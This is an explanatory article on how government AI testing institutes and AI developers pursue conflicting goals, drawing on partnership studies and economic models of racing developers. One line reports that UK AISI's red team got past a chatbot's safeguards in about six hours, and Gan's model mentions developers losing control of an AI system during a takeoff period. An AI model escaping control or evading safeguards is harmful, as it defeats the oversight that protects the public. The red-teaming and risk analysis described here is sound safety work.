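# Conflicting objectives between regulators and developers in joint AI safety arrangements

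## What joint safety arrangements are and what each side wants

A joint safety arrangement is a continuing agreement in which a public body and an AI developer share work on making AI safer. Developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the advanced AI models behind products like ChatGPT. The public body is often a small government institute of technical specialists. In much of the shared work, these specialists test whether a model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a company's network.

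The two sides work together because each has something the other lacks. Developers have the models and know how they built them, while governments hold secret information. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of the British testing body, argued that only governments can test for national-security dangers, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. It also argued that nobody outside the companies could verify the results of the companies' own tests.

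Britain announced its institute, called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) since 2025, at a summit of world leaders on AI safety in November 2023. It has roughly 100 employees, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). President Biden's administration created the US AI Safety Institute, also in 2023. The Commerce Department under President Trump renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

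Such arrangements are a type of public-private partnership (PPP), in which public and private bodies share resources, risks and rewards. Governments have mostly used PPPs for roads, hospitals and water systems, where a private partner puts up the money and earns it back over many years. AI testing involves little of that financing, but it has the same basic difficulty that two organisations have to do one job while wanting different things from it.

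### Four kinds of arrangement

In a **testing agreement**, a developer lets a public body examine its models, usually before their public release (pre-deployment testing). CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A **voluntary accord** is a public promise, usually by several companies at once, that has no legal force. On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

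A **code of practice tied to a law** spells out one way to meet duties that the law states in general terms. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the EU's code for its AI Act.

In an **outside audit**, an external evaluator tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. The signatories of the White House Accord promised to work with such an evaluator, but the government does not appoint one or prescribe a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

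These kinds overlap, since an accord can include a promise of audits. They differ most in what happens when a developer stops cooperating. Nobody can take a company to court for leaving the White House Accord, which Trump described to reporters as morally binding. A company that stays out of the EU code still has to obey the AI Act and must prove its compliance some other way. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

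### Testers that cannot stop a release

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules. Many of the public bodies that test AI models have no such power. British ministers wrote in their institute's founding paper that it "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute receives models under voluntary agreements, as the journalist Paul Sandle reported in August 2026.

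CAISI is in much the same position. Nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to its experts, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), did not change this. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. Under its terms, the framework must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or clearance.

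"Public partner" means any government body in a joint safety arrangement, with or without legal powers. It is a wider term than "regulator", which is often the wrong word for the government side.

The EU has a true regulator in the Commission's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to require a developer to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the office prefers technical talks with companies and keeps these powers for cases where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

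A developer that dislikes UK AISI's findings can release its model anyway, and one that dislikes the institute's methods can end the testing. UK AISI therefore has much more reason to keep developers willing than a body with the power to demand access would. To remove this dependence, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The British minister responsible, Kanishka Narayan, told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem the better option.

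A developer may deal day to day with a testing institute that has no authority over it and still face a government that can halt its product within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the controls covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, and that the company responded by cutting off every customer. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. CAISI is part of that department but had only a peripheral role in the decision, according to Transformer.

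### What each side seeks

Neither side has a single aim. These are the usual ones, though their weight varies between countries, companies and years.

| Partner | Goal | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public partner | Public safety | Fewer accidents and attacks that involve AI |
| | National security | Early warning of models that help with hacking or weapons |
| | Knowledge | Officials who understand what new models can do |
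| | Domestic industry | Strong national AI companies and wide use of AI |
| | Political credit | Visible successes for the people in charge |
| Developer | Safety | Fewer dangerous failures of its own models |
| | Revenue | More paying customers |
| | Early release | Reaching the market before competitors |
| | Secrecy | Keeping training methods and unreleased models private |
| | Legitimacy | Public trust, with outside support for its safety claims |
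| | Lighter or more predictable rules | Fewer legal duties, or duties it can plan for |

The public partners' founding documents combine safety aims with the promotion of AI. UK AISI's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. In the same document, ministers expected its work to make wider adoption of AI easier and to increase Britain's stake in an important technology.

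CAISI's instructions conflict more sharply, because the small office is supposed to both look for faults in American models and defend the American industry abroad. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reproduces the task list that the Commerce Department gave it in June 2025. The tasks include evaluating the danger that AI models pose in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

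No mandate lists political credit as an objective, so observers have to infer from officials' conduct that they want it. Trump published the White House Accord on his own social network, with a page of signatures. When the export controls on Anthropic ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick posted that his side had worked closely with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Both men may have had other reasons for these posts.

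Safety deserves to be taken seriously as one of the developers' goals. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weak points. His team recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and he told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Companies also have good commercial reasons to want this help, since a model that gives out hacking advice is bad for business.

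Outside testing works against the developers' remaining goals, speed and secrecy. A test takes time, and officials who find a danger may ask for more time. In June 2026, AI analysts said developers might fear that security officials would judge their models risky and slow them down, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Secrecy also limits what testers can learn. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train their leading models, although it would help them judge what a test may have missed.

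In June 2026, OpenAI asked for compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI and for independent audits, which is more than the Trump administration wanted. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes this to both genuine concern about safety and business interest, because compulsory reviews would favour large, well-funded companies and might keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. That explanation is plausible, but we can't tell from the request alone which motive is stronger.

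Regulators and developers share several goals. Both want to prevent a disaster, learn what a model can do before criminals do, and stop foreign thieves from stealing it. A government that wants a strong national industry also wants its developers to earn money. The government's desire for political credit is also compatible with the developer's desire for legitimacy, because a successful round of testing lets the minister claim to have protected the public and lets the company claim that someone independent has examined its model.

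Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a limit to this common ground in June 2026, after the White House asked his company to restrict a new model to government-approved customers. He wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The Hindustan Times quoted him in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

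### Different, conflicting and incompatible goals

Partners can want different things without quarrelling. In a hypothetical case, the trouble starts when a developer has finished a new model and will give a public partner at most 10 days to test it before release, because a competitor is about to launch.

Suppose the public partner wants to brief ministers on the model's knowledge of biology, while the developer wants a list of faults to repair. These goals differ, but the same tests can serve both without either side giving anything up.

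Goals **conflict** when one partner can get more only if the other gets less, but a compromise is still possible. Testing time is an example, because every day the testers gain is a day the developer loses. If the testers need at least 7 days to do useful work and the developer will accept at most 10, any period from 7 to 10 days is acceptable to both, though they may argue bitterly over the exact length.

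Now suppose the testers need 21 days. The goals are now **incompatible**, meaning that no agreement on the present terms can meet both partners' minimum demands. A compromise of 15 days would be too long for the developer and too short for the testers, so each would do better with no deal. In general, if *T* is the shortest period the testers can work with and *D* is the longest the developer will accept, they can reach a deal on time alone only when *T* ≤ *D*.

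The words "on the present terms" matter because different terms might make the goals compatible. The partners could agree on a staged release, in which the developer opens the model to a small group of vetted customers on day 10, the testers keep testing, and everyone else gets access after day 21. The developer would get its launch and some revenue, and the testers would get their three weeks before the model spreads widely. This works only if the testers' fear is wide access. If they think even a vetted customer could do serious harm with the model, staging leaves the goals as incompatible as before.

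Real negotiations are harder to interpret because the partners seldom reveal their true limits. The first draft of Trump's June 2026 order provided for up to 90 days of government access before release, while technology companies pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The final order allows up to 30. This does not prove that either side was bluffing. Firm limits of 90 and 14 would have ruled out a deal on time alone, but the order's terms differ from those of the invented case. The scheme is voluntary and 30 days is a ceiling, so a developer can offer less. The 30 days also run up to the model's release to other "trusted partners", which leaves room for a staged launch.

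### Three ideas from economics

A **principal** is a person or organization that relies on another, the **agent**, to act on its behalf. The agent has its own goals and the principal cannot watch everything it does, so the agent's work may drift towards serving those goals. Under the White House Accord, the government is the principal and the companies are its agents. An auditor is a second agent, and its position is difficult because the public relies on its verdict while the developer can limit its access or dismiss it.

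**Information asymmetry** exists when one partner knows things that matter to the other and can withhold them. In 2023 the UK government described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public, which it attributed to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns. Governments can also know things that developers don't. Trump's order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and officials are to share the results with developers only "as appropriate".

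An **incomplete contract** is an agreement that cannot specify what the partners should do in every future case. Agreements about AI are bound to be incomplete because nobody can list the abilities of models that do not exist yet. The drafters of CAISI's 2026 testing agreements deliberately left them flexible for this reason. When something unforeseen happens, the partners have to bargain again, and the one with more to lose if the arrangement breaks down will usually concede more.

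## What studies of public-private partnerships found about conflicting goals

Joint AI safety arrangements are too few and too recent for a broad comparison of their results. Public-private partnerships have a much longer record, and researchers have published more than a thousand papers about them. Trouble over goals is one of the most common problems they report, and in some cases it helped halt a project. But much of the evidence comes from case studies, and in most of them the government is buying something, which it is not doing when it tests an AI model.

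### A review of 159 papers

The broadest summary is *Risks in Public–Private Partnerships* (Rybnicek, Plakolm and Baumgartner, 2020). The researchers wanted to list risks that would apply to partnerships in any sector, because earlier reviews had mostly looked at one industry, country or problem at a time.

A January 2017 search of a business database covered peer-reviewed papers in English, published from 2000 to 2016, with "public private partnership" or a variant in the title or keywords. It returned 1,839 records, or 1,331 without duplicates. Removing those that used the abbreviation PPP for something else, such as purchasing power parity, left 1,104.

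Two reviewers then judged each paper separately. They dropped papers they could not obtain, papers that were not scientific and papers that were not really about PPPs. They also dropped papers on developing countries and nonprofit organisations, where they expected the risks to differ, and papers that did not discuss risks to the partnership itself. This left 159 papers.

For each paper, two reviewers recorded the method, sector, country and risk factors on a form, and a third researcher settled their disagreements. The reviewers began with a list of factors from earlier work, including a study of motorway public-private partnerships, and added, changed and removed factors as they read. Eight factors came up most often.

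| Risk factor | Papers naming it | Share of the 159 | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 94 | 59% | Slow negotiations, gaps, ambiguous terms |
| Resources | 93 | 58% | Cost overruns, inexperienced staff, different time horizons |
| Objectives | 71 | 45% | Conflicting goals, differing strategies, unclear goals |
| Structure | 63 | 40% | Unclear roles, poor coordination |
| Commitment | 62 | 39% | Partners who do not identify with the project or put in little effort |
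| Environment | 57 | 36% | Political change, weak demand, unforeseen events |
| Communication | 50 | 31% | Too little contact, information that arrives late or not at all |
| Trust | 49 | 31% | Too much or too little monitoring, lack of openness |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because a paper could name several of the eight factors. The average paper named more than three.

The 45% for objectives means that 71 papers named trouble with objectives as relevant, in some cases without making it their main subject. It does not measure how many partnerships failed or how many of the failures were caused by conflicting goals. The reviewers excluded papers that did not discuss risks, so partnerships that ran smoothly had less chance of being counted. A researcher who interviews the partners in a delayed motorway project will also hear about their quarrels, whether or not the quarrels caused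 the delay. Rybnicek and colleagues infer from the 93 papers on resources that problems with resources are likely to occur, which does not follow from a count of papers.

The reviewers distinguish three kinds of trouble with objectives. Partners may have **conflicting goals**, with the company wanting high profits, early revenue and low costs, and the public body wanting jobs and better services over the long term. They may agree on a result but have **differing strategies** for reaching it. Or their goals may be **unclear**, so that nobody knows quite what outcome to expect. The 45% covers all three, so the share of papers that named conflicting goals in particular could be much lower.

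The reviewers' table lists some disagreements over goals under other headings. When a company wants quick returns and the government is investing for the long term, the reviewers classify this as a resource problem. They classify partners' use of a PPP mainly to serve their own interests as a commitment problem. They also use "conflicting goals" loosely. Profit and jobs are different goals, but whether one partner can get more only at the other's expense depends on the project.

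The papers report that conflicting goals can cause partners to quarrel or misunderstand each other, leave one side with information that the other lacks, and weaken commitment. Some partners start to follow their own strategy. A project may stall or fail because the partners never agreed on its goals or because they ranked them differently. Rybnicek and colleagues collected these effects from individual studies and did not measure how large or common they are.

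The claim that conflicting goals can lead to standstill and failure rests partly on a 2005 study by Koppenjan of nine infrastructure projects in the Netherlands, where goals were only part of the trouble. According to a summary published by ICMA, an association of local-government managers, the barriers included doubtful economics, struggles between levels of government, and the difficulty of tying the partners' goals together.

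### How a partnership in Utrecht fell apart

Klijn and Teisman, public-administration researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam, followed three Dutch projects to rebuild the areas around railway stations. Their 2003 article shortens a conference paper, *Institutional and Strategic Barriers to Public-Private Partnership* (2002), which gives more detail on who did what. The Utrecht project had the most dramatic history.

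Utrecht's central station lies inside a shopping centre, Hoog Catharijne, and the plans for the area also covered the Jaarbeurs, a trade-fair and conference centre. They included 330,000 square metres of offices, 1,750 apartments and 61,200 square metres of shops. They were also meant to improve public space by adding squares and making the station easier to reach.

The partners' goals differed most clearly over this public space. The city wanted it and expected the private partners to help pay for it. Winkelbeheer Nederland, the company behind the shopping centre, prioritized its existing investments there. The Jaarbeurs was willing to put money into public space if new shops could open around its own site.

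The national government, the Dutch railways, the Jaarbeurs and the shopping centre's owner drew up the first plans in the early 1980s. A memorandum of understanding followed in 1988 and a master plan in 1993, but the city and the three landowners still disagreed. The city then formed a development corporation with three large property developers, none of which had any existing interest in the area. In mid-1995 the landowners blocked its initiatives, and the corporation practically stopped working.

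The city went back to the landowners in 1996, and in December 1997 they presented a joint design. The city council tentatively approved it, although a new local party, Leefbaar Utrecht ("Liveable Utrecht"), was organising opposition. The partners also agreed on investments in public space, provided the national government contributed.

The Jaarbeurs' share of that money depended on the new shops. Winkelbeheer at first allowed talks about them but then blocked the plan because it regarded shops as its own territory. The Jaarbeurs could not go on without the shops and stopped cooperating with the city. When the partnership collapsed in spring 2000, both companies said they withdrew because they would have had to invest too much in the public space.

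Leefbaar Utrecht won the local election shortly afterwards and began to amend the plans. In 2002 the city consulted residents on two new versions and adopted the greener one, which had more trees and restored canals. Important questions about transport and money were still open some 20 years after the first plans. Klijn and Teisman doubted whether the project could still be called a "partnership".

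The city and the Jaarbeurs had conflicting goals from the start, because every guilder the Jaarbeurs spent on squares saved the city a guilder. They could compromise as long as the new shops made it worthwhile for the Jaarbeurs to pay. Without the shops, the contribution was more than the Jaarbeurs would accept, and the goals became incompatible on the existing terms. A quarrel between two companies caused this, so the conflict was not simply between public interest and private profit.

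Besides conflicting goals, Klijn and Teisman blame the number and variety of organisations involved, each one's rules and habits, and the strategies the partners chose. They say each organisation's procedures and rewards encouraged it to protect its own territory. They criticise the Dutch housing and planning ministry for the same thing, saying it wanted to give subsidies and set conditions but refused to take on any of the risk.

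### Smaller deals in Amsterdam and The Hague

In Amsterdam, two banks and the railways' property arm promised to invest 2 billion guilders in buildings above a planned road and rail tunnel if the government built and paid for the tunnel. Talks about financing it dragged on without result. City officials felt they were spending a lot of time without getting firm financial promises, and the companies complained that their efforts had little influence. The city went back to negotiating with each partner separately.

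The Hague also lost momentum, partly because a pension fund that held an important site opposed the plans. In 1999 the city singled out a 400-by-400-metre area around the station and developed it first. By 2002 it had an agreement with several private partners that contained firmer financial obligations than their 1997 agreement.

In each of these cases, Klijn and Teisman see partners begin with a joint plan and end up dividing the work, each responsible for its own part under a contract. Klijn and Teisman regard this as a loss, because a partnership was meant to produce something its members could not produce separately. The Hague case suggests a more favorable view, since a small agreement that partners keep can be worth more than an ambitious one they abandon.

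Klijn and Teisman trace the retreat partly to what each side fears. A government can survive a financial loss if voters accept it, but it gets into trouble when it raises hopes and then disappoints them. Companies have to show results, so they invest little and share little knowledge until they have a contract. Klijn and Teisman give the example of a road surface that was safer in rain but more slippery in icy weather, and became a political risk after a media fuss about the ice. They think companies have learned from such episodes to offer governments standard products. They base this account on ideal types of public and private behaviour and present it as a tool for further research.

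### A Swedish project that succeeded

Partners can also finish a project despite different goals. Ruuska and Teigland (2009), in *Ensuring project success through collective competence and creative conflict in public–private partnerships*, studied Bygga Villa, a Swedish partnership in which 16 members from government, industry and universities developed an internet portal for the private construction industry. The greatest challenge was the potential for conflict, which came from differing goals, scarce resources and interdependent tasks.

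The partnership still succeeded. Ruuska and Teigland credit a jointly written charter, a project leader who was good at sharing knowledge among the members, joint problem-solving and open communication. They also believe the members made productive use of their disagreements by talking them through.

Bygga Villa shows that a partnership can succeed even when its members have different goals. But one successful project cannot show that conflict helps, or that the same methods would have saved the Utrecht partnership. The Utrecht partners were arguing over large investments and over who could open shops next to whose property, while Bygga Villa's web portal probably threatened much less of what its members already owned.

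### Why similar goals can also cause trouble

Vangen and Huxham (2012), in *The Tangled Web*, argue that both similar and different goals can help or hinder a partnership. Partners with similar goals find it easier to commit to a joint aim, but if their goals are too similar, they may be rivals and withhold information from each other. Partners with different goals tend to bring different skills and resources, which is often the reason for working together, but they may also try to take the work in different directions.

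Vangen and Huxham developed this argument by helping organisations with their collaborations and studying what happened. They began in the 1990s with eight public agencies and nonprofit organisations that were trying to agree on a direction for their joint work. They interviewed each member twice and arranged the answers in a map of about 900 linked ideas. Later they analysed data from 45 further situations, ranging from single workshops to relationships lasting years.

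In one case, a woman trying to start a collaboration between universities worked hard to get every potential partner to a first meeting. The representative of one powerful organisation sat through it with his arms folded. She concluded that he had come only to make sure that nothing happened, and nothing came of the meeting. Vangen and Huxham attribute this to rivalry between organisations with similar goals, but they rely on her reading of his motives.

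Having different goals did not guarantee success either. A working group on child poverty and a forum on supply chains both struggled for years, and most of their members seemed to have little understanding of any shared goal. The forum closed without obvious achievements. The working group became productive only after it had received an outside goal and new resources and most of the original partners had left.

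Vangen and Huxham conclude that every collaboration mixes similar and different goals, and that managers have to work with this mixture. They give a reason why partners with different goals sometimes do better, which is that each has something the other needs and they are not competing for the same thing. They do not show that such partners do better overall.

They also warn against taking stated goals at face value. They sort goals by whose they are, whether they came from a member or an outsider, whether they are genuine, whether they depend on the collaboration, whether they concern the result or the way of working, and how openly the partner states them. The man who set up one regional economic project told them privately that he did not think the project was important. He wanted the organisations to start talking and build trust so that they could act quickly together later. The official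 goal, which concerned unemployment, brought them in.

Hidden goals make goal conflict harder to study, because a study that compares mission statements may find agreement where there is none. Goals also change during a project. Williams, Parker and colleagues, in *A Process Study of Evolving Paradoxes and Cross-Sector Goals*, note that researchers know little about how the joint goals of such partnerships evolve.

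### The missing measurement

Case studies can show how a quarrel over goals stopped a project, but not how much more often projects fail when goals conflict. Measuring that would require recording the partners' goals at the start of many similar projects, following the projects to the end and comparing the results. Asking partners afterwards is less reliable, because those in a failed project have an incentive to blame the other side's goals.

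Statistical studies since 2020 have come closer to measuring the effect of conflicting goals. They use surveys and models to relate conflict between PPP partners to project performance, and they separate conflict over the process from conflict over outcomes. But partners can fight about paperwork even when their goals are identical, or settle their differences before a fight starts when their goals are opposed. These studies therefore estimate the effect of conflict rather than of conflicting goals, and a sound estimate of the latter still seems to be missing.

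### From motorways to AI models

In a typical public-private partnership, the government is the customer, so it can tie payment to its goals. Some contracts fine the company for finishing late or reward it for finishing on time. UK AISI is not the developers' customer, so it has no payment to withhold if one of them gives it too little time.

The partners in a motorway project also both want the road to open, even if they argue about its cost. In AI testing, a public institute can do its job well and find that a model is dangerous and should be delayed, which is the result the developer hoped to avoid. Studies of construction projects are of little use for understanding that situation.

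Some of the studies that Rybnicek and colleagues reviewed found that careful auditing helps partners trust each other. Others found that too much monitoring destroys trust, and in one case it became an unnecessary burden that strained the whole project. A ministry with a reliable builder can respond by checking less, but a testing institute cannot cut back much because checking is its purpose. At most, it can avoid tests and paperwork that produce no useful information.

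The mutual dependence seen in public-private partnerships carries over only in part to joint AI safety arrangements. In the Dutch projects, few companies had the money and knowledge to take part, so partners were hard to replace. Klijn and Teisman observed that this made them less worried about being punished for not cooperating. It also led them to resume talks, cautiously, even after the collapse in Utrecht.

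Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so they are also hard to replace. But the dependence is more one-sided, because a developer can release a model without UK AISI. The developer may want help finding faults or fear the government's reaction if it refuses, but it still depends on the government less than a landowner depends on a city that decides what can be built on the land.

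Legal power changes this balance. Klijn and Teisman list legal power, such as a city's zoning plan, with money and political legitimacy among the resources that Dutch governments brought to their projects. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer or have a model restricted, so it is closer to a Dutch city's position than UK AISI or CAISI is. Such powers do not guarantee that a government gets its way, since Utrecht's landowners could block the city for years.

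The findings about information apply best to AI. A partner with different goals has a reason to withhold facts whether or not one partner is paying the other, and the outsider usually has no other way to get them. UK AISI's lack of information about how developers train their leading models fits this pattern, but it does not prove that conflicting goals are the cause, because developers would guard those methods from competitors even if they and the institute agreed on everything.

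Unclear goals can also cause harm in partnerships that involve no construction contract. A developer that discloses a weakness to CAISI may reasonably wonder whether the office will prioritise finding dangers or defending American industry, and CAISI's own staff may struggle to define success.

Vangen and Huxham studied mostly public agencies and charities, which were seldom each other's customers, so their argument about similar and different goals depends less on who pays whom. If their argument applies to AI, a developer may show a government institute things it would never show another developer. The institute has secret knowledge about weapons and does not sell a competing model. Another developer might understand the first developer's model better, but would also gain a competitive advantage from seeing it.

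Of the findings on public-private partnerships, the usual division of roles applies least well to AI safety arrangements. In much of the literature, the company is in a hurry and the government takes the long view. Klijn and Teisman likewise describe governments as anxious to avoid risk and companies as alert to opportunity. In June 2026, OpenAI reversed these roles by asking for compulsory testing, a stricter rule than the government wanted.

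## Why competition and shared risk make the partners' goals differ

A developer can want its whole industry to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. It gains from reaching the market before its competitors, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The rest falls on others and is called the **hazard externality**.

When a public partner negotiates with one developer at a time and asks for another month of testing, that developer loses ground to its competitors, while those competitors and the public get much of the added safety. The two partners can therefore disagree about the extra month even if they agree exactly on how dangerous the model is.

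### A model of three racing developers

Gan (2026) quantifies this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three developers has its own AI models and computing power (compute), and divides the compute among capability research, safety research, and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, so each developer chooses only how much to put into capability research.

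During this period the developers may lose control of an AI system or cause some other catastrophe with it. The danger grows as models become more capable and as they improve faster, and it shrinks as safety knowledge builds up. A developer that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months with dangerous models in use. Under Gan's main assumptions, the added safety knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

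A catastrophe at one developer destroys everything all three stand to gain, so each has a reason to care about safety. If there is no catastrophe, each developer ends up with a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins commercial leadership, worth Π.

Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% probability corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

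### The price of a month's delay

Let *V* be the amount by which *H* would fall if all three developers took one more month. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would add months as long as

*V* ≥ *r*

where *r* is the cost of waiting a month for one's money. A developer deciding alone, in a race where the three are level, accepts the month only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Gan calls the right-hand side of each formula a hurdle.

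| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate: the share of its value that a payoff loses with each month of waiting | 0.0025, or 0.25% |
| *κ* (kappa) | Strength of a head start: each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^*κ* | 0.075 |
| *π* (pi) | The prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, Π/(Π + *NB*) | 0.5 |

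With this *κ*, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are level.

To see how the second formula works, suppose one developer waits a month while the others carry on. The wait lowers its expected gain by 0.25% because its money comes later. Its 33% chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points, or one twentieth. Since the prize makes up half of its expected gain, this lowers the gain by another 2.5%, for a total of 2.75%.

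In return, total hazard falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two developers have not slowed down. The month is worth taking if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%.

Under a common rule, no developer falls behind the others by waiting, so the 2.5% loss no longer applies. The developers also receive all of *V*. Their only remaining cost is the 0.25% from receiving money later, so the racing developer's hurdle is 33 times as high as theirs.

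Suppose a month's delay by all three developers would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 74%. That is a fall in cumulative hazard of about 3.9%, which lies between the two hurdles. Each developer would refuse to wait alone, but all three would be better off under a rule that made them wait.

The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.25 points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and discounting for 0.25. This split understates the externality's importance. A developer loses 2.5% by falling behind in the contest, and this becomes 7.5% only because the developer gets a third of the benefit of its own restraint. Gan finds that the contest explains 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule if one removes the contest before the externality, but 39% if afterwards. The average is 65%.

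### Slowing alone, and safety without a speed limit

| Case | Compute put into capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule level and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 57% |
| All three put 25% into safety and still race | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
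| Common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 6% |

The takeoff period lasts 18 months in the race and 69 months under the unlimited common rule. A developer that slows to the common-rule level on its own achieves only 27% of the rule's reduction in risk, because its rivals cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute and then carry on. If the prize is small enough compared with the business that each developer keeps anyway, rivals speed up instead when one developer slows slightly.

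More safety research helps, but less than one might expect. When Gan raises safety research's share of compute from 5% to 25%, the developers put all their remaining compute into capability research because speed has become less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe still falls by 21 percentage points. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the probability would be 4%.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord, which provides for audits but does not limit speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each developer still gains as much from going faster. The accord could still reduce the danger by making developers do more for safety. The model does not include the audits, so we cannot use it to estimate how often an auditor would find a dangerous fault in time for the developer to repair it.

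### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. Gan assumed that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that produces this share. The 8.3% is therefore how high the hurdle must be for developers to race that fast, if the other assumptions are right, and not a measurement of how developers behave.

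If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The difference in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would push developers beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these general estimates because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens.

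Revenue from customers during the takeoff period does not count either. This is why the developers in the safety experiment can put 25% of their compute into safety, 75% into research and none into serving customers. A real company needs customers to pay for its chips, so it would probably speed up less than they do.

The common rule serves the developers' joint interest, which may differ from the public's. Gan's calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which would be a reason to go slower still, and the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, which would be a reason to go faster. The 69 months are therefore not a recommendation, and a government might reject the speed that suits all three developers best.

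### Could rivals slow down without a rule?

Developers in Gan's model choose a level of research once and keep to it, but real companies watch each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

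If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm whose capabilities are far ahead of safety does better by pausing to protect its own profits. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety advances faster and when firms care more about long-term profits.

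This is a serious objection to the view that only a binding rule can slow developers down, but it applies best to firms that can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. The longer they stay hidden, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding. The secrecy developers want for their unreleased models makes voluntary restraint harder.

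### Rules that lower safety and rules that help everyone

Companies that work on the same product can leave safety to each other, just as rivals can. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first chooses how much to invest in the AI's performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment and sells the product, and the two share the revenue.

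The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. A weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

Suppose that without a rule, the developer brings a product's safety up to 6 and the specialist raises it to 10. The regulator then requires the specialist to reach 9. The developer can now stop at 4 and save money, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. With more work left to do, the specialist stops at the legal minimum, and the product ends up at 9 instead of 10.

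Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules have this effect in a broad class of cases, where costs rise with the square of investment and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The effect can also occur when weak rules cover both companies, but not when they cover only the developer. A government that tries to spare its AI developers by regulating only the companies that use their models therefore risks this effect if it sets a low standard.

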